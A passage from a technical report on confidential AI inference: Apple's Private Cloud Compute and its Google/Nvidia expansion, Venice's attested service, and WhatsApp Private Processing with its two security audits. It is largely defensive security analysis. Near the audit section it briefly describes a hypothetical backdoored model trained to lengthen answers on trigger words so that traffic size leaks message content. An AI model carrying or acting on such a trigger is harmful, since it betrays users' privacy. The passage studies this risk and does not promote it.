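where SHA-256 is a standard fingerprint function, "‖" means that the two values are joined together, and the salt is an extra value stored with the credential. Anyone who holds all the pieces can work out which long-lived credential a request belongs to, and so which requests came from the same device. Dittmar and colleagues concluded that only the node processing the request receives all of them. An honest node would discard them, but a compromised one could connect the requests it happened to receive from one person, without learning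 the person's name from the credential. In the example above, that would make the occasional captured message more valuable to the attacker.

Their tests of the model also partly supported the claim of statelessness. They repeated selected questions between December 2025 and early March 2026 and got the same answers, with no sign that earlier requests had influenced later ones. This makes it less likely that Apple was feeding stored requests back to the model, but a node that saved requests without using them would have passed the same test.

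*Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026) credits the more serious finding to Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry. According to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), the flaw was in the program that sets up a node as it starts. The program trusted file locations supplied from outside, so a doctored software package could place files where they did not belong, with full administrator rights and before the node's normal protections were running. Selmanaj used this flaw and the log filter whose source code Apple had published in 2024 to redirect some of the node's operating records to a server he controlled.

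In the reported examples, the records described requests but did not include their text. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* reports that the records included the app that made a request, the type of task, identifiers, the response time and the number of tokens in the prompt and answer. For the doctor's message, such records could show that someone had asked for a summary of a long text in the Mail app. Apple's source code marked some of this information as unsuitable for public logs.

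Worse for the design, attestation would not have revealed the change. It covered the approved software but not the files on the node's writable disk, and one of those, a settings file, could alter how the approved software behaved. A phone can detect changes only to what the hardware measures, so it would have received the same fingerprint from the altered node as from a clean one.

Selmanaj worked only in the Virtual Research Environment, not on Apple's production servers. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the public record of the flaw, says an attacker would need a privileged position on the network, so an ordinary user could not exploit it just by sending a prompt. It lists every release before 5E290.3, which fixed the flaw, as affected. Apple paid $150,000, equal to the maximum it had advertised in 2024 for exposing sensitive request information from a privileged network position.

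The case is good evidence for Apple's decision to open the system to researchers, since Selmanaj found the flaw with tools and source code that most cloud providers don't release. It also shows how much security depends on people looking for flaws, because devices had correctly accepted the affected releases as genuine. *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Apple has since limited how many bounty reports a researcher may have open, after unchecked AI-generated findings overwhelmed its reviewers. The limit may help staff reach credible reports sooner, but it has also raised concern about delays to serious ones.

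Researchers now have more to examine than in 2024. According to a comparison by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents, Apple's revised security guide covers agents that use tools, image generation and the analysis of home security video. One agent handles a continuing conversation with "bounded cross-request state", meaning that some information carries over from one request to the next. Apple originally promised that a node would retain nothing after returning its response. For these conversations, a reviewer has to establish what the system keeps between responses, which nodes can read it and when it is deleted.

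## Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud and Nvidia GPUs

On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that it would run Private Cloud Compute on Nvidia graphics processors in Google's data centres for the most demanding requests, such as complex reasoning and agents that use tools. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the five requirements of the original system remain "exactly the same". The grounds for believing that Apple meets them have changed, though. Apple could previously point to chips it designed, in servers it had photographed and inspected. For these requests, it now depends on hardware from three other companies, including Google, which also runs the data centres.

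Most requests should still be handled outside Google. The smaller models run on the user's device or on Apple's own servers, and only the most powerful one runs at Google, on servers dedicated to Apple, according to 9to5Mac (2026). A request for a simple summary of the doctor's message might never reach Google, but a request to compare it with a year of earlier letters and then book an appointment might well.

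Apple also used technology from Google's Gemini models to build its new models, but this gives Google no access to users' data if the models run on machines that Google can't look into. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, told reporters that Apple uses none of the models Google offers its own customers. He said of users' requests, "They're never accessible to anyone", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026).

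### Who supplies what

The isolation now comes from confidential virtual machines (CVMs) built with Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). Each CVM has its own temporary key for encrypting memory. Google rents out such machines as an ordinary cloud product. In *Verifiable, private AI*, Google engineering and product leads Lugani and Narjala (2026) promise customers protection with "a few clicks and no code changes". They also announced that TDX would soon come to a newer line of Google's machines, built on Intel's latest server processors.

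Google's own contribution is Titan, a security chip it installs across its fleet. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes Titan as a hardware root of trust, the component that every later check depends on. Titan helps establish that a server started with the right firmware, the low-level software that runs before the operating system.

| | Apple's own servers | Google Cloud |
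|---|---|---|
| Who runs the building | Apple | Google |
| What runs the model | Apple's chips | Nvidia Blackwell GPUs |
| What isolates the request | Apple's restricted operating system | CVMs under Intel TDX, with Nvidia's GPU protection |
| Where the node keeps its private key | Secure Enclave | A separate CVM |
| Who vouches for the most sensitive parts | Apple | At least two independent vendors |
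| Who approves the software | Apple | Apple |

### How Nvidia seals a GPU

TDX protects the CPU and its memory, but most of a language model's computation runs on the GPU, which an ordinary CVM treats as an untrusted outside device. Nvidia's confidential computing mode brings the GPU inside the protected area. Nvidia publishes only outlines of how this works. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University, reconstructs the details from the parts of the software the researchers could observe and from Nvidia's patents. They used an H100, a GPU from the Hopper generation, which preceded Blackwell.

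When the GPU starts, a small security processor runs code that nobody can change. The processor checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware before letting it run, and the remaining pieces go through similar checks. The CVM's driver, which controls the GPU, passes some of this firmware to the GPU through memory that the host can alter. This is safe as long as the signature check works, because the GPU would reject an altered file.

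The GPU also needs a way to show which firmware it started. Nvidia burns a unique secret into each GPU during manufacture. At startup, the GPU derives its attestation key from this secret and measurements of certain firmware, so changing that firmware produces a different key.

The driver and the GPU then agree on a shared secret without exposing it to the host, and use it to derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic. Gu and colleagues list 44 of these keys on an H100.

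An administrator can normally also get into a GPU through software on the host, which can read and change the control registers, small storage locations that govern how the chip behaves, and read the GPU's memory directly. Confidential mode puts a firewall in front of both. Gu and colleagues tested it by trying to read the whole register area from outside, about 4.2 million locations. With the protection off, 7.94 percent of them returned data. With it on, 0.02 percent did, or 1,042 locations. Nvidia has not documented what most of its registers do, so the researchers could not tell whether the ones still readable matter, and they asked Nvidia to explain them.

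Before the CVM sends any data to the GPU, it requests a signed attestation report. It traces the signature through a chain of five certificates to Nvidia's root certificate, using its own copy of the root so that a compromised driver can't substitute a fake. It also checks with Nvidia whether any certificate has been revoked. Then it compares the report with Nvidia's reference values, as Meta's system does.

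The doctor's message can now go to the GPU. The CPU has already turned it into tokens inside the CVM. The CVM encrypts the tokens and places them in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the host can see. The GPU fetches the encrypted data and decrypts it inside a protected region of its own memory. The answer comes back the same way. The CVM and the GPU both count the transfers, so the GPU would detect an old encrypted message if the host resent it. When the GPU releases memory, one of its security processors wipes that memory.

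### What outsiders cannot inspect

A company can switch all of this on without rewriting its programs, but few people outside Nvidia can examine how it works. Nvidia has open-sourced some drivers, but the GPU's firmware is closed-source, and so is most of CUDA, the software that programs use to send work to an Nvidia GPU.

Gu and colleagues found six routes by which data travels between the CVM and the GPU and tried to judge whether each was secure. Because the software is closed, they could not judge the route CUDA uses, which carries users' data and the model's weights. They saw CUDA request encryption keys for that traffic, which is encouraging, but they could only describe what the software should do with the keys. The doctor must therefore rely on Nvidia's word, and on the absence of contrary evidence, that the message is protected at this crucial step.

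On the other routes, the researchers found that Nvidia encrypts the contents of commands but leaves some of the surrounding information readable. A hostile host could follow the progress of certain operations, and large transfers took measurably longer, which could reveal their size. In some cases the host might also reorder, repeat or suppress commands, so the weaknesses affect whether the GPU works correctly as well as what leaks. None of them exposed the text of a prompt. The researchers reported the weaknesses to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the surrounding information too.

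The test machine used an AMD processor and a single H100, so the results may not apply exactly to Apple's Intel processors and Blackwell GPUs. For example, the driver's code suggests that Blackwell can start its firmware through a different security processor. But an auditor of Apple's new service faces the same closed firmware, which Apple can't open on Nvidia's behalf.

### Memory, links and speed

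Nvidia's Hopper GPUs do not encrypt their memory, a limit that Meta acknowledges in its own service. The memory is in the same sealed package as the processor, so an attacker would have to open the package and probe the tiny connections inside, at considerable risk of destroying the chip. Nvidia does not claim to protect against such attacks, which is hard to reconcile with its publicity for the Apple partnership, where it says that "no one, not even the system's builders" can look at users' data.

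A second limit of the Hopper generation, documented by Meta, is that data also travels unencrypted between GPUs. This matters more as models grow. Apple's announcement did not give the size of its largest model, but The Next Web's *Apple rebuilt Siri on Google’s AI and Nvidia’s chips* puts it at 1.2 trillion parameters. Even at one byte per parameter, the weights would take up 1,200 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80, and a Blackwell GPU holds more but still only a fraction of the total. The model therefore has to be spread over several GPUs, which pass one another intermediate results computed from the user's prompt. An eavesdropper on an unencrypted link could read data derived from the doctor's message, but not the message itself.

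Nvidia designed Blackwell to encrypt these links as well. Blackwell also supports Trusted I/O, a newer feature that lets the GPU access the CVM's private memory if the processor supports it, so data doesn't have to go through the staging buffer. Gu and colleagues could not test either feature on their machine. Apple did not mention either in its announcement, so outsiders can't assume its service uses them.

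Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting data as it moves between the CPU and GPU, because the GPU does its arithmetic on unencrypted numbers as usual. A prompt of 2,000 tokens, stored at four bytes per token, is only 8 kilobytes and takes negligible time to encrypt. The KV cache for the same conversation was about 260 megabytes in the earlier Llama example, over 30,000 times as much. Encryption barely slows a server that keeps the cache on the GPU, but it has a much larger effect on one that repeatedly moves the cache to the CPU's memory and back. Google promises "minimal performance impact" for the confidential Blackwell machines it rents to other customers, but Lugani and Narjala give no measurements to support this.

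### Apple's additional safeguards

Apple added its own protections to those the makers of these rented parts provide. It says it does not depend on confidential computing alone to stop an attacker with privileged access outside the CVM.

Confidential computing normally treats the host's software as hostile and excludes it from the trusted computing base, so nobody has to inspect it. Apple instead includes everything, from the firmware and the host's operating system to the application. All of it has to meet Apple's requirements for public inspection, and none of it may give an administrator a way in. Apple does this because someone who controls the host can learn a good deal without decrypting anything, by watching timing and patterns of memory use. Gu and colleagues also assumed an attacker who controls the host for every leak they confirmed. If the host can run only published software,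 an attacker cannot install a program there to monitor this activity. Apple and Google built an open-source version of the host software for this purpose.

The drawback is that reviewers have far more code to read, and a flaw in any of it could matter. Inspecting the software also doesn't protect against someone who attaches equipment to the machine.

Apple's second addition addresses the danger of trusting a single chip maker. Attestation must rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that could leak users' data if compromised. An attacker who stole an Intel attestation key, as researchers did in the 2025 TEE.fail attack, could forge Intel's part of the evidence but would still lack the other vendor's. This partly answers Trail of Bits' objection that Apple vouched for its own hardware in the original design. It is less reassuring against someone with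 long physical access to a server, who might attack both chips. Apple did not say in the announcement which vendors vouch for which components.

Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service, mainly to guard against tampering in the supply chain. Intel sells the same processors to anyone, so an attacker can buy one and use it to produce a genuine report. With the ledger, a machine needs both a valid signature and enrollment by Apple. How much this protects a user depends on who checks the ledger and when, which Apple did not explain in June. The ledger also doesn't show whether someone has opened and modified an enrolled machine.

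The remaining measures limit the damage from a malicious request. Each request arrives in a separate process that only reads the incoming network data, and the system frequently replaces the shared program that runs the model. The system keeps the private keys in another CVM that receives no outside input. Someone who exploited a flaw in the model-running program might see the requests it was handling but could not easily take the keys, and would lose access when the program was next replaced.

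Google can't load its own software into the system, because Apple devices accept only software that Apple has approved. Users are still exposed to a bad release from Apple.

### How far the rollout has got

In June, Apple said the new system would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during the summer preview. Some early requests could therefore have run without all of these protections, and Apple did not say which would come last. By July the service was still in preview, and Apple had not disclosed the regions involved or the terms of its deal with Google, according to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026).

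The pop-up that appeared in July made it less clear whether Google can read the data. Christoffel found it in shape-generation features in Apple's office apps on iOS 26 and in the drawing app Freeform on the iOS 27 test version. It asks permission to send data to Google Cloud. MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (2026) adds that, according to the prompt, Google may not train on the data or keep it long term. Such a rule would hardly be necessary if Google were technically unable to read the data. Apple may have included it as an extra assurance, or these features may run outside Private Cloud Compute. Christoffel connects them to the new system, but the prompt's wording doesn't confirm that they use it.

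Siri AI reached the public in September. Apple had promised an update to its security guide and details of a research programme by the end of the year. ConductAtlas's comparison showed that parts of the guide have changed, but it is unclear from public reporting up to early December whether the guide fully describes the Google machines or whether every protection is running.

The accounting firm Ernst & Young examined how Apple sets up Private Cloud Compute servers, but that examination (Apple, 2026) can't fill this gap. It covered a period that ended on 30 April, more than five weeks before Apple announced the expansion.

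Apple has promised to publish all the compiled software and to give participants in its bounty programme access to live machines in a research mode. If it does, researchers will be able to check more than they could before, including the physical hardware, which they could not test with the earlier virtual machine.

### Venice and the parts anyone can rent

Companies much smaller than Apple can now assemble a similar service. In June Google began offering confidential machines with Blackwell GPUs in preview, along with free software that encrypts a prompt on the user's device and decrypts it only inside one of these machines. Specialist firms rent out comparable equipment. The main thing these smaller companies lack is Apple's control over the phone, the server software and everything between them.

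Venice, a service that gives access to many AI models, offers an encrypted option on sealed machines. Juraj Bednar, who wrote a program that connects to it, spent several days checking what its attestation proved. He reports in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* that the basic protection is real. His program encrypts the prompt on the user's computer with a key from an Intel TDX attestation, so Venice's own network carries only the encrypted version.

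However, a gateway decrypts the prompt before it reaches the model. The gateway, which the company Phala runs inside a sealed machine, then sends the prompt over a new encrypted connection to a router, which forwards it to a machine with a GPU. The user can check only the gateway directly and has to rely on it to check the next machine. That can work if the user knows what code the gateway runs and that code stops the request when a check fails. Bednar found problems with both conditions. On Venice's route, the system recorded the result of the later check but did not stop the request if the check failed.

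The gateway also assembled its program each time it started, partly from files saved earlier. It should have run one fixed file whose fingerprint the hardware had measured. A user who verified the attestation would therefore know how the gateway started but not exactly what it ran afterward. Selmanaj found a related gap in Apple's system, where files outside the measurement could change how approved software behaved.

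Another finding was that someone may have been able to install a key that let an administrator log in to the sealed machine with full rights, and the attestation did not reveal whether anyone had. Apple removed remote login from its nodes to rule this out. The approved settings also allowed public logs and detailed error messages, which could expose fragments of failed requests. The measurements covered neither the program that ran the model nor the model's weights, so a user could not confirm which model had produced the answer.

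Bednar does not report that anyone had read a customer's prompt, and he still considers the service much better than relying only on a provider's promise not to keep logs. His own program gives him an interest in the subject, but he points to similar results from Andrew Miller, who runs a public dashboard that tests about twenty such providers daily. In a separate report on Venice, Miller also found that attestation covered only parts of the system.

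Venice's encrypted option can't properly carry tool calls, the structured instructions a model produces to make a program search a file or run a command. Bednar's software has to infer them from the model's text, and a coding agent he ran this way broke down after a few exchanges. Customers who need a dependable agent may therefore choose Venice's ordinary "private" tier, where the protection is mostly contractual.

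## WhatsApp Private Processing and its two audits

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so its owner, Meta, cannot read them. This becomes a problem when a user wants an AI model to summarise them. Meta considers phones too weak to run a model that does this well, but sending the messages to an ordinary server would give Meta access to them.

Private Processing is Meta's attempt to offer AI tools on WhatsApp while keeping messages private. In *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), Meta announced summaries and writing suggestions as its first uses and promised to publish components of the system for researchers to study. WhatsApp has since used it for Incognito Chat, a private way to talk to Meta's AI, according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*.

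Meta relies on other companies for the phones, the processors (AMD and Nvidia), the relay (Fastly) and the transparency log (Cloudflare). A user therefore has to trust more companies than a user of Apple's original system, but Meta would need help from one of the others to break some of its promises. Meta still writes the phone app and most of the server software, and controls the data centres.

### Asking for a summary

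Suppose the doctor's message has set off a long discussion in a family's WhatsApp group, and one relative taps a button to summarise the 80 unread messages. Until that tap, the app sends none of them to Private Processing. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), an audit by the security company NCC Group, examined what the app sends afterwards. In the version NCC Group reviewed, the request contained the text of each message, its sender's display name, a random identifier and the phone's country setting. It left out photos, recordings and any messages that had already disappeared from the chat. The system has since grown, and Meta's white paper of October 2026 counts calls and media among the "messages" it covers.

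The app first needs an anonymous credential. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), Trail of Bits' audit report, describes how Meta can approve a credential without seeing it. The method uses points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add these points or multiply them by a whole number, but working out which number someone multiplied by is practically impossible.

Meta has a secret number *k* and publishes the point *Y* = *kG*, where *G* is a fixed point that everyone uses. The phone picks a random string *x* and converts it into a point *H(x)*. It hides this point by adding *rG*, where *r* is another random number, and sends Meta the sum. Meta multiplies the sum by *k* and returns

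*k*(*H(x)* + *rG*) = *kH(x)* + *rY*.

The phone has *r* and *Y*, so it can subtract *rY*, which leaves *kH(x)*. When it later uses the credential, it sends *x* and a fingerprint computed from *x* and *kH(x)*. Meta can recompute the fingerprint from *x* and *k*, and a match proves that it approved the credential. But Meta saw neither *x* nor *H(x)* when it approved the credential, so it can't tell whose credential this is.

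The request then goes through Fastly's relay to Meta's gateway. Once the gateway has picked a server, some features stop using the relay and send the rest of the encrypted traffic directly over Meta's network, which may reveal the user's IP address to Meta. Meta says it still prevents targeting by choosing later connections at random, limiting retries and keeping the pool of servers above a minimum size.

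### What AMD's processor protects

The chosen server runs a CVM under AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization-Secure Nested Paging). A small security processor inside the AMD chip manages the keys that encrypt each CVM's memory. The encryption also depends on each block's location in memory, so a block that the host moved elsewhere would decrypt to nonsense.

The host still decides which physical memory each virtual machine uses. A hostile host could try to restore an old page of memory or make two addresses point to the same page. To prevent that, the chip keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page and checks it whenever a program looks up an address. The host can still refuse to run the CVM, which interrupts the service without exposing any messages.

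As the CVM starts, the security processor measures the CVM's firmware, its operating system kernel, the kernel's start-up settings and a small initial file system. The initial file system contains a fingerprint of the main file system and checks the main file system against it before handing over control. A program in the main file system then checks each application before loading it. The CVM loads its applications only once, and Meta has to restart it to change them, so nobody can replace an application after the check.

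The chip signs its attestation reports with a key that it derives from its firmware version numbers and a secret that AMD burned into it. When AMD fixes a flaw and Meta installs the update, the chip gets a new key, and AMD issues a certificate that links the key to that chip and those firmware versions.

### The phone's checks

Ordinary encrypted web connections use a protocol called TLS. The server presents a certificate from a recognised authority that confirms the server's name, but not which software it runs. Meta uses a variant called RA-TLS (remote attestation over TLS), which puts the attestation inside the certificate.

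The phone opens the connection by sending a random number. Inside the CVM, a program called the attestation agent creates a new public and private key pair. It gathers the phone's random number, AMD's certificates and the log's signatures for the software into a bundle. It requests a report from the security processor that contains fingerprints of both the public key and the bundle. The security processor adds its own measurements and signs the result. The agent places the report, the bundle and the public key in a certificate and sends it to the phone.

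The phone makes the following checks before it sends any messages:

| What the phone checks | What the check guards against |
|---|---|
| The attestation matches the random number the phone has just sent | Someone reusing an old report |
| The report contains the fingerprint of this connection's public key | Someone attaching a genuine report to their own key |
| The signature leads through AMD's certificates to the AMD root key stored in the app | A report that no AMD chip signed |
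| The chip's patch level meets a minimum stored in the app | Old firmware with known flaws |
| Cloudflare has signed the fingerprint of each required component, under the expected name | Software that Meta never logged |
| The signatures have not expired, and no component is on the revocation list | A logged version that later turned out to be unsafe |

The phone also checks that the CVM runs with the right security settings, such as debugging disabled. If every check passes, the phone and the CVM agree on a temporary key, and the phone sends the 80 messages.

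### Inside the sealed machines

The messages arrive at a CVM called the orchestrator, which decrypts them and passes them to another CVM, which has a GPU and runs the language model. In the 2025 version, a second model, the Output Guard, then checked whether the summary met Meta's standards. RA-TLS also protects the connections between these machines. Meta hides the amount of traffic between the orchestrator and any model that classifies messages, because an observer could use it to guess how the model had classified them.

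The phone directly checks only the orchestrator, which in turn checks the model machines. Venice's users depend on a similar chain, in which a failed check did not stop the request. In Meta's system, the phone has some influence over the later checks because it sends the orchestrator the current time, the lowest patch levels it will accept and the log keys it trusts. The orchestrator compares the time and patch levels with its own and uses the stricter values. Every log key the orchestrator relies on must also be one the phone trusts.

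The CVM that runs the model returns the summary through the orchestrator, which encrypts it for the phone. The orchestrator has no database and doesn't write messages to storage, and the model's CVM discards its working data after each request. Someone who recorded the encrypted traffic and broke into the CVM a week later would not find the temporary keys needed to decrypt that traffic. Meta also restarts the CVMs regularly, and each one gets a new memory key when it restarts. Between restarts, deletion depends on the software, as it does on Apple's nodes.

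### Cloudflare's signed list

Cloudflare records each software fingerprint that Meta submits, along with the time and the next sequence number, and signs the entry. The CVM sends this signature to the phone as the log receipt. The app has Cloudflare's public key built in, so it can check the signature without contacting Cloudflare.

Many transparency logs use a Merkle tree, which combines the fingerprints of the entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint represents the whole log. Changing any entry changes that final fingerprint, so two researchers can confirm that they have the same history by comparing one short string. About 20 fingerprints are enough to prove that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries.

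Cloudflare's log for Meta, by contrast, is not based on a Merkle tree, according to a footnote in Meta's white paper that calls it "a simple log maintained by a third party." Each entry has its own signature but no mathematical link to the entries before it. If one researcher downloaded entry 500 in January and another downloaded it in June, Cloudflare could give the second researcher a different fingerprint with an equally valid signature. The two would find out only if they compared that entry.

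Hess and colleagues pointed out this weakness in 2025 and suggested a modest improvement. Each new log fingerprint could include the previous one:

*D*ₙ₊₁ = SHA-256(*D*ₙ, *T*ₙ₊₁),

where *D*ₙ is the log's fingerprint after *n* entries and *T*ₙ₊₁ is the new entry. If two researchers had the same latest fingerprint, they would know that all their earlier entries matched too. Meta replied that rewriting the log would require two separate companies to collude, and that future versions would let people verify the log cryptographically instead of trusting a third party. The white paper still described the simple log in October 2026. It also calls the log append-only, but that property depends on Cloudflare's honesty.

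### What an outsider can verify

Meta logs five kinds of item and makes three available to eligible researchers: the compiled programs, the revocation lists and the identities of the servers allowed to take part. The other two, the models and the system prompts (Meta's standing instructions to the models), stay private. Meta logs their fingerprints, so researchers can see that a model has changed but not how its behaviour has changed. In 2025, Meta planned to show the private items only to outside reviewers who had signed confidentiality agreements.

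A researcher with access to the programs can search them for code that copies messages and check that their fingerprints match the log. Users can help by turning on an in-app report, off by default, that records what the phone sent and the response, attestation and Cloudflare signature it received. A researcher could compare the report with the public log to see whether the phone had connected to software that others had never seen.

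Researchers still can't confirm that a program came from the source code Meta describes, because the builds were not fully reproducible when Trail of Bits finished its review. They may also have to wait, typically up to 90 days, for a program that contains a confidential security fix from another company, and phones can use the new program in the meantime.

Keeping the models private matters less than keeping the programs private would, because Meta loads the models in a format that can't run code. But a model can still affect privacy. Hess and colleagues considered a model trained to give unusually long answers whenever a message contained certain words. Someone watching the encrypted traffic could notice the long answers without decrypting them. The researchers rated the risk as low, and Meta agreed that such an attack would be sophisticated and would reveal little about unidentified users.

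### What may leave the machine

Meta's engineers can't log in to a CVM in production, so Meta allows out a few kinds of data that they need to keep the service running.

- While a CVM is starting up, its text logs can leave without restriction. This ends once the CVM has created its encryption keys, before any user's messages arrive.
- After that, a text log can leave only if it matches a pattern that Meta has approved in advance.
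- Records with fixed fields may include a request's identifier, the type of operation and details of an error. The application has to remove sensitive text from the error details first.
- Numerical counters leave without further filtering, since Meta says they contain no user data. The system also exports total processor and memory use and the GPU's temperature and power consumption.
- Engineers can run a small, fixed set of diagnostic commands, some with limits on how often.

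The filters are part of the measured software, so researchers can inspect them and Meta can't quietly loosen them on one machine. The data they let through can still reveal something about a person's request. If only one person used a machine in a given minute, its total processor use would partly reflect that person's request. This may be why Meta limits how finely it measures system activity over time.

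Responses could also leak through the phone app. Hess and colleagues found that the Android app could record the server's response in Meta's ordinary logs when certain errors occurred. Meta's specification allowed it to keep data recorded on the phone for 30 or 90 days, depending on the type. The sealed server can't prevent this logging, because the phone has to decrypt the response to show it to the user. Meta left the issue unresolved and said it relied on code review and on collecting as little data as possible.

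### The Trail of Bits audit

In February 2025, before the system launched, six Trail of Bits consultants spent a combined twelve weeks examining it. They had the source code and access to working machines, and they focused on what a dishonest Meta employee could do. They found no sign that Meta could see users' data while the servers processed it, or that the servers kept the data afterwards. They also found 28 issues, and rated eight high severity, four medium, four low and twelve informational.

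One high-severity issue was that the CVM loaded some settings from a disk supplied by the host after the hardware had taken its fingerprint, so the fingerprint did not cover them. One file could set environment variables, which are named values that programs read at startup and that can make them load extra code. A Meta employee with control of the host could have run spying software inside the CVM with full rights, and phones would still have accepted the fingerprint. Selmanaj later found a similar gap in Apple's system. Meta now allows only a fixed set of variables and restricts the length and characters of their values.

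Another issue involved ACPI tables, which describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. The host supplies these tables to a CVM, and they can contain small programs that the operating system runs as it starts. A hostile host could supply a false table describing a nonexistent device and use it to read or change the CVM's memory. The measurement did not cover the tables, so the attestation would have looked normal. Meta replaced the program that starts the CVM with one based on Project Oak, an open-source project from Google. The new program compares the tables with an expected fingerprint, which is now part of the measurement.

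The app also relied on the patch level that the chip's firmware reported about itself, without checking it against AMD's certificate for the chip's signing key. Suppose the current level is 8 and an attacker has taken over firmware at level 3. That firmware can report level 8, but it can't produce the signing key for level 8, and AMD's certificate for its actual key lists level 3. Without the check, the app could have accepted a chip with old, compromised firmware as fully updated. Meta fixed this by making the app check the certificate.

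The fourth flaw was that phones could not tell whether an attestation was fresh. The CVM's report did not include a random number from the phone, so the same report worked for any number of connections. An attacker who broke into a CVM once could have copied its private key and report, then impersonated it from an ordinary computer. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) calls this a "permanent backdoor", because one brief break-in would have exposed later users too. Meta fixed the flaw by adding the random number, which is listed first in the table of checks.

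These flaws were more dangerous in combination. The app accepted a report from any genuine AMD chip, whoever owned it. An employee could have bought a chip, taken as long as necessary to extract its signing key at home, and then used the key on Meta's network. Researchers had already published signing keys extracted from some AMD chips, and Hess and colleagues noted that AMD was still issuing certificates for them. The app's acceptance of any genuine chip was a fifth high-severity issue, which Meta has only partly fixed. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised servers in the log, which gives auditors a list to check but does not prove where a chip came from or whether someone has tampered with it.

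Two other high-severity issues were simpler mistakes. Cloudflare kept test logs for Meta alongside the real one, and the app did not check which log a signature came from, so Meta could have hidden a version of the software that spied on users in a test log that nobody watched. Meta had also turned on the GPUs' confidential mode without requiring proof that it was on, so a fake device could have recorded data. Meta fixed both issues.

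The last of the eight was the lack of reproducible builds. Hess and colleagues judged the system by a standard they call "eventual transparency", which a system can meet even if malicious code gets in, as long as someone is likely to discover it later. They thought the original system failed this test because a single engineer could have added malicious code that Meta's own security staff would probably never find. Meta has since automated its builds and begun recording where each component comes from. The auditors count this as a partial fix, since outsiders still can't rebuild the programs.

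The audit also found ways Meta could have linked an anonymous credential to a person. Meta's server could have used a different secret number *k* for one person and later recognised their credential by testing which number fitted. It could also have deliberately given that person a wrong answer and watched for a credential that failed. Phones now get the public key from Fastly, which is supposed to give everyone the same one, and they require a mathematical proof that Meta used the matching secret number.

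### What Meta left open

Before launch, Meta had fixed 16 of the 28 issues, partly fixed four and left eight unresolved, according to an article by Trail of Bits. The article opens with the claim that Meta patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. That is more favorable than the audit, which lists two high-severity issues, chip ownership and reproducible builds, as only partly resolved.

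None of the eight issues left open had a rating above low. Meta gave a reason for each:

| Issue left open | Rating | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| A user's region and the timing of requests could help identify them | Informational | Hard to exploit once many people use the service |
| Other data Meta collects could help single out a user | Informational | No evidence that these logs allow it |
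| The phone app could log sensitive data | Low | Code review and collecting less data reduce the risk |
| A future quantum computer could decrypt recorded traffic | Informational | Work on stronger encryption is under way |
| The length of an encrypted answer is visible | Low | An attack would be difficult and reveal little |
| Fingerprints of private files don't cover the files' names | Low | The private files can't run code |
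| Memory activity could reveal text as the server splits it into tokens | Informational | Meta will follow the research and strengthen its systems |
| Cloudflare could rewrite the log | Informational | It would have to collude with Meta |

Some of these answers are stronger than others. Renaming a model file is less dangerous now that the files can't run code. The answer about Cloudflare is weaker, because the log is meant to be a check on Meta, and users can't detect collusion between the two companies. The ratings also partly reflect what the auditors agreed to leave out. Hess and colleagues rated the log's weakness as informational because collusion between Meta and Cloudflare was outside their review.

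### The NCC Group audit

NCC Group's audit was almost twice as large as the other. Its cryptography, hardware and AI teams spent 115 person-days on the message summary service in the first half of 2025, mainly reading source code. Bakos Lang and colleagues assessed seven promises, including that only the user can start a request, that the servers keep nothing and that outsiders can verify Meta's claims. They reported 21 findings. By the end, Meta had fixed 16, left one low-risk finding unfixed because of planned development, and accepted the risk of the other four.

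They singled out three findings, all of which Meta addressed. The host could have given the CVM extra network connections, which might have leaked private data. Meta supplied the gateway's encryption keys, so it could have given one user a special key and recognised that user's requests. The phone did not check how old a log signature was, so an attacker could have kept using an old version with known flaws indefinitely.

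Trail of Bits had also found the last two, but rated the missing age check as informational. Heise's *Writing Help* counts these shared findings twice when it adds the two audits together to get 49 vulnerabilities. The overlap is some evidence that the auditors found the more obvious problems. But NCC Group put the extra network connections first, while Trail of Bits did not list them as a separate finding, which suggests that a third team might find more.

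According to Bakos Lang and colleagues, users still have to trust Meta not to hide malicious behaviour in closed-source software, to control who can use its signing keys, and not to collude with Fastly or Cloudflare. Users must also trust the WhatsApp app, which performs every check in the table above. Its source code isn't public, and the auditors say that verifying its behaviour from the compiled app would take considerable work. A malicious version of the app could skip the checks or send the messages elsewhere.

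The auditors also described AMD's and Nvidia's protections as fairly new, with "imperfect track records". They considered physical attacks on the hardware improbable only if phones reject chips that Meta doesn't own. Trail of Bits found that Meta had only partly achieved this.

Both audits examined the system while Meta was still developing it, and neither covered the version described in the October 2026 white paper. Trail of Bits recommended further reviews as the system matured, including a review of the GPU checks once they were finished.

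### Implementation flaws and hardware limits

Trail of Bits concludes that the problems "weren't fundamental flaws in the TEE model" but gaps in how Meta had built and deployed its system. That conclusion is clearly right for the four flaws described in detail above, because Meta fixed all of them by changing its own software, without AMD having to redesign anything. Trail of Bits also expects other companies to make the same mistakes.

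Meta's list of threats partly supports this judgement. It includes specific protections against several attacks that resemble the auditors' findings. Measurement and log entries guard against unmeasured code, the random number guards against stolen certificates, and expiry dates and the revocation list guard against old software. A reviewer can check whether each protection is present and works.

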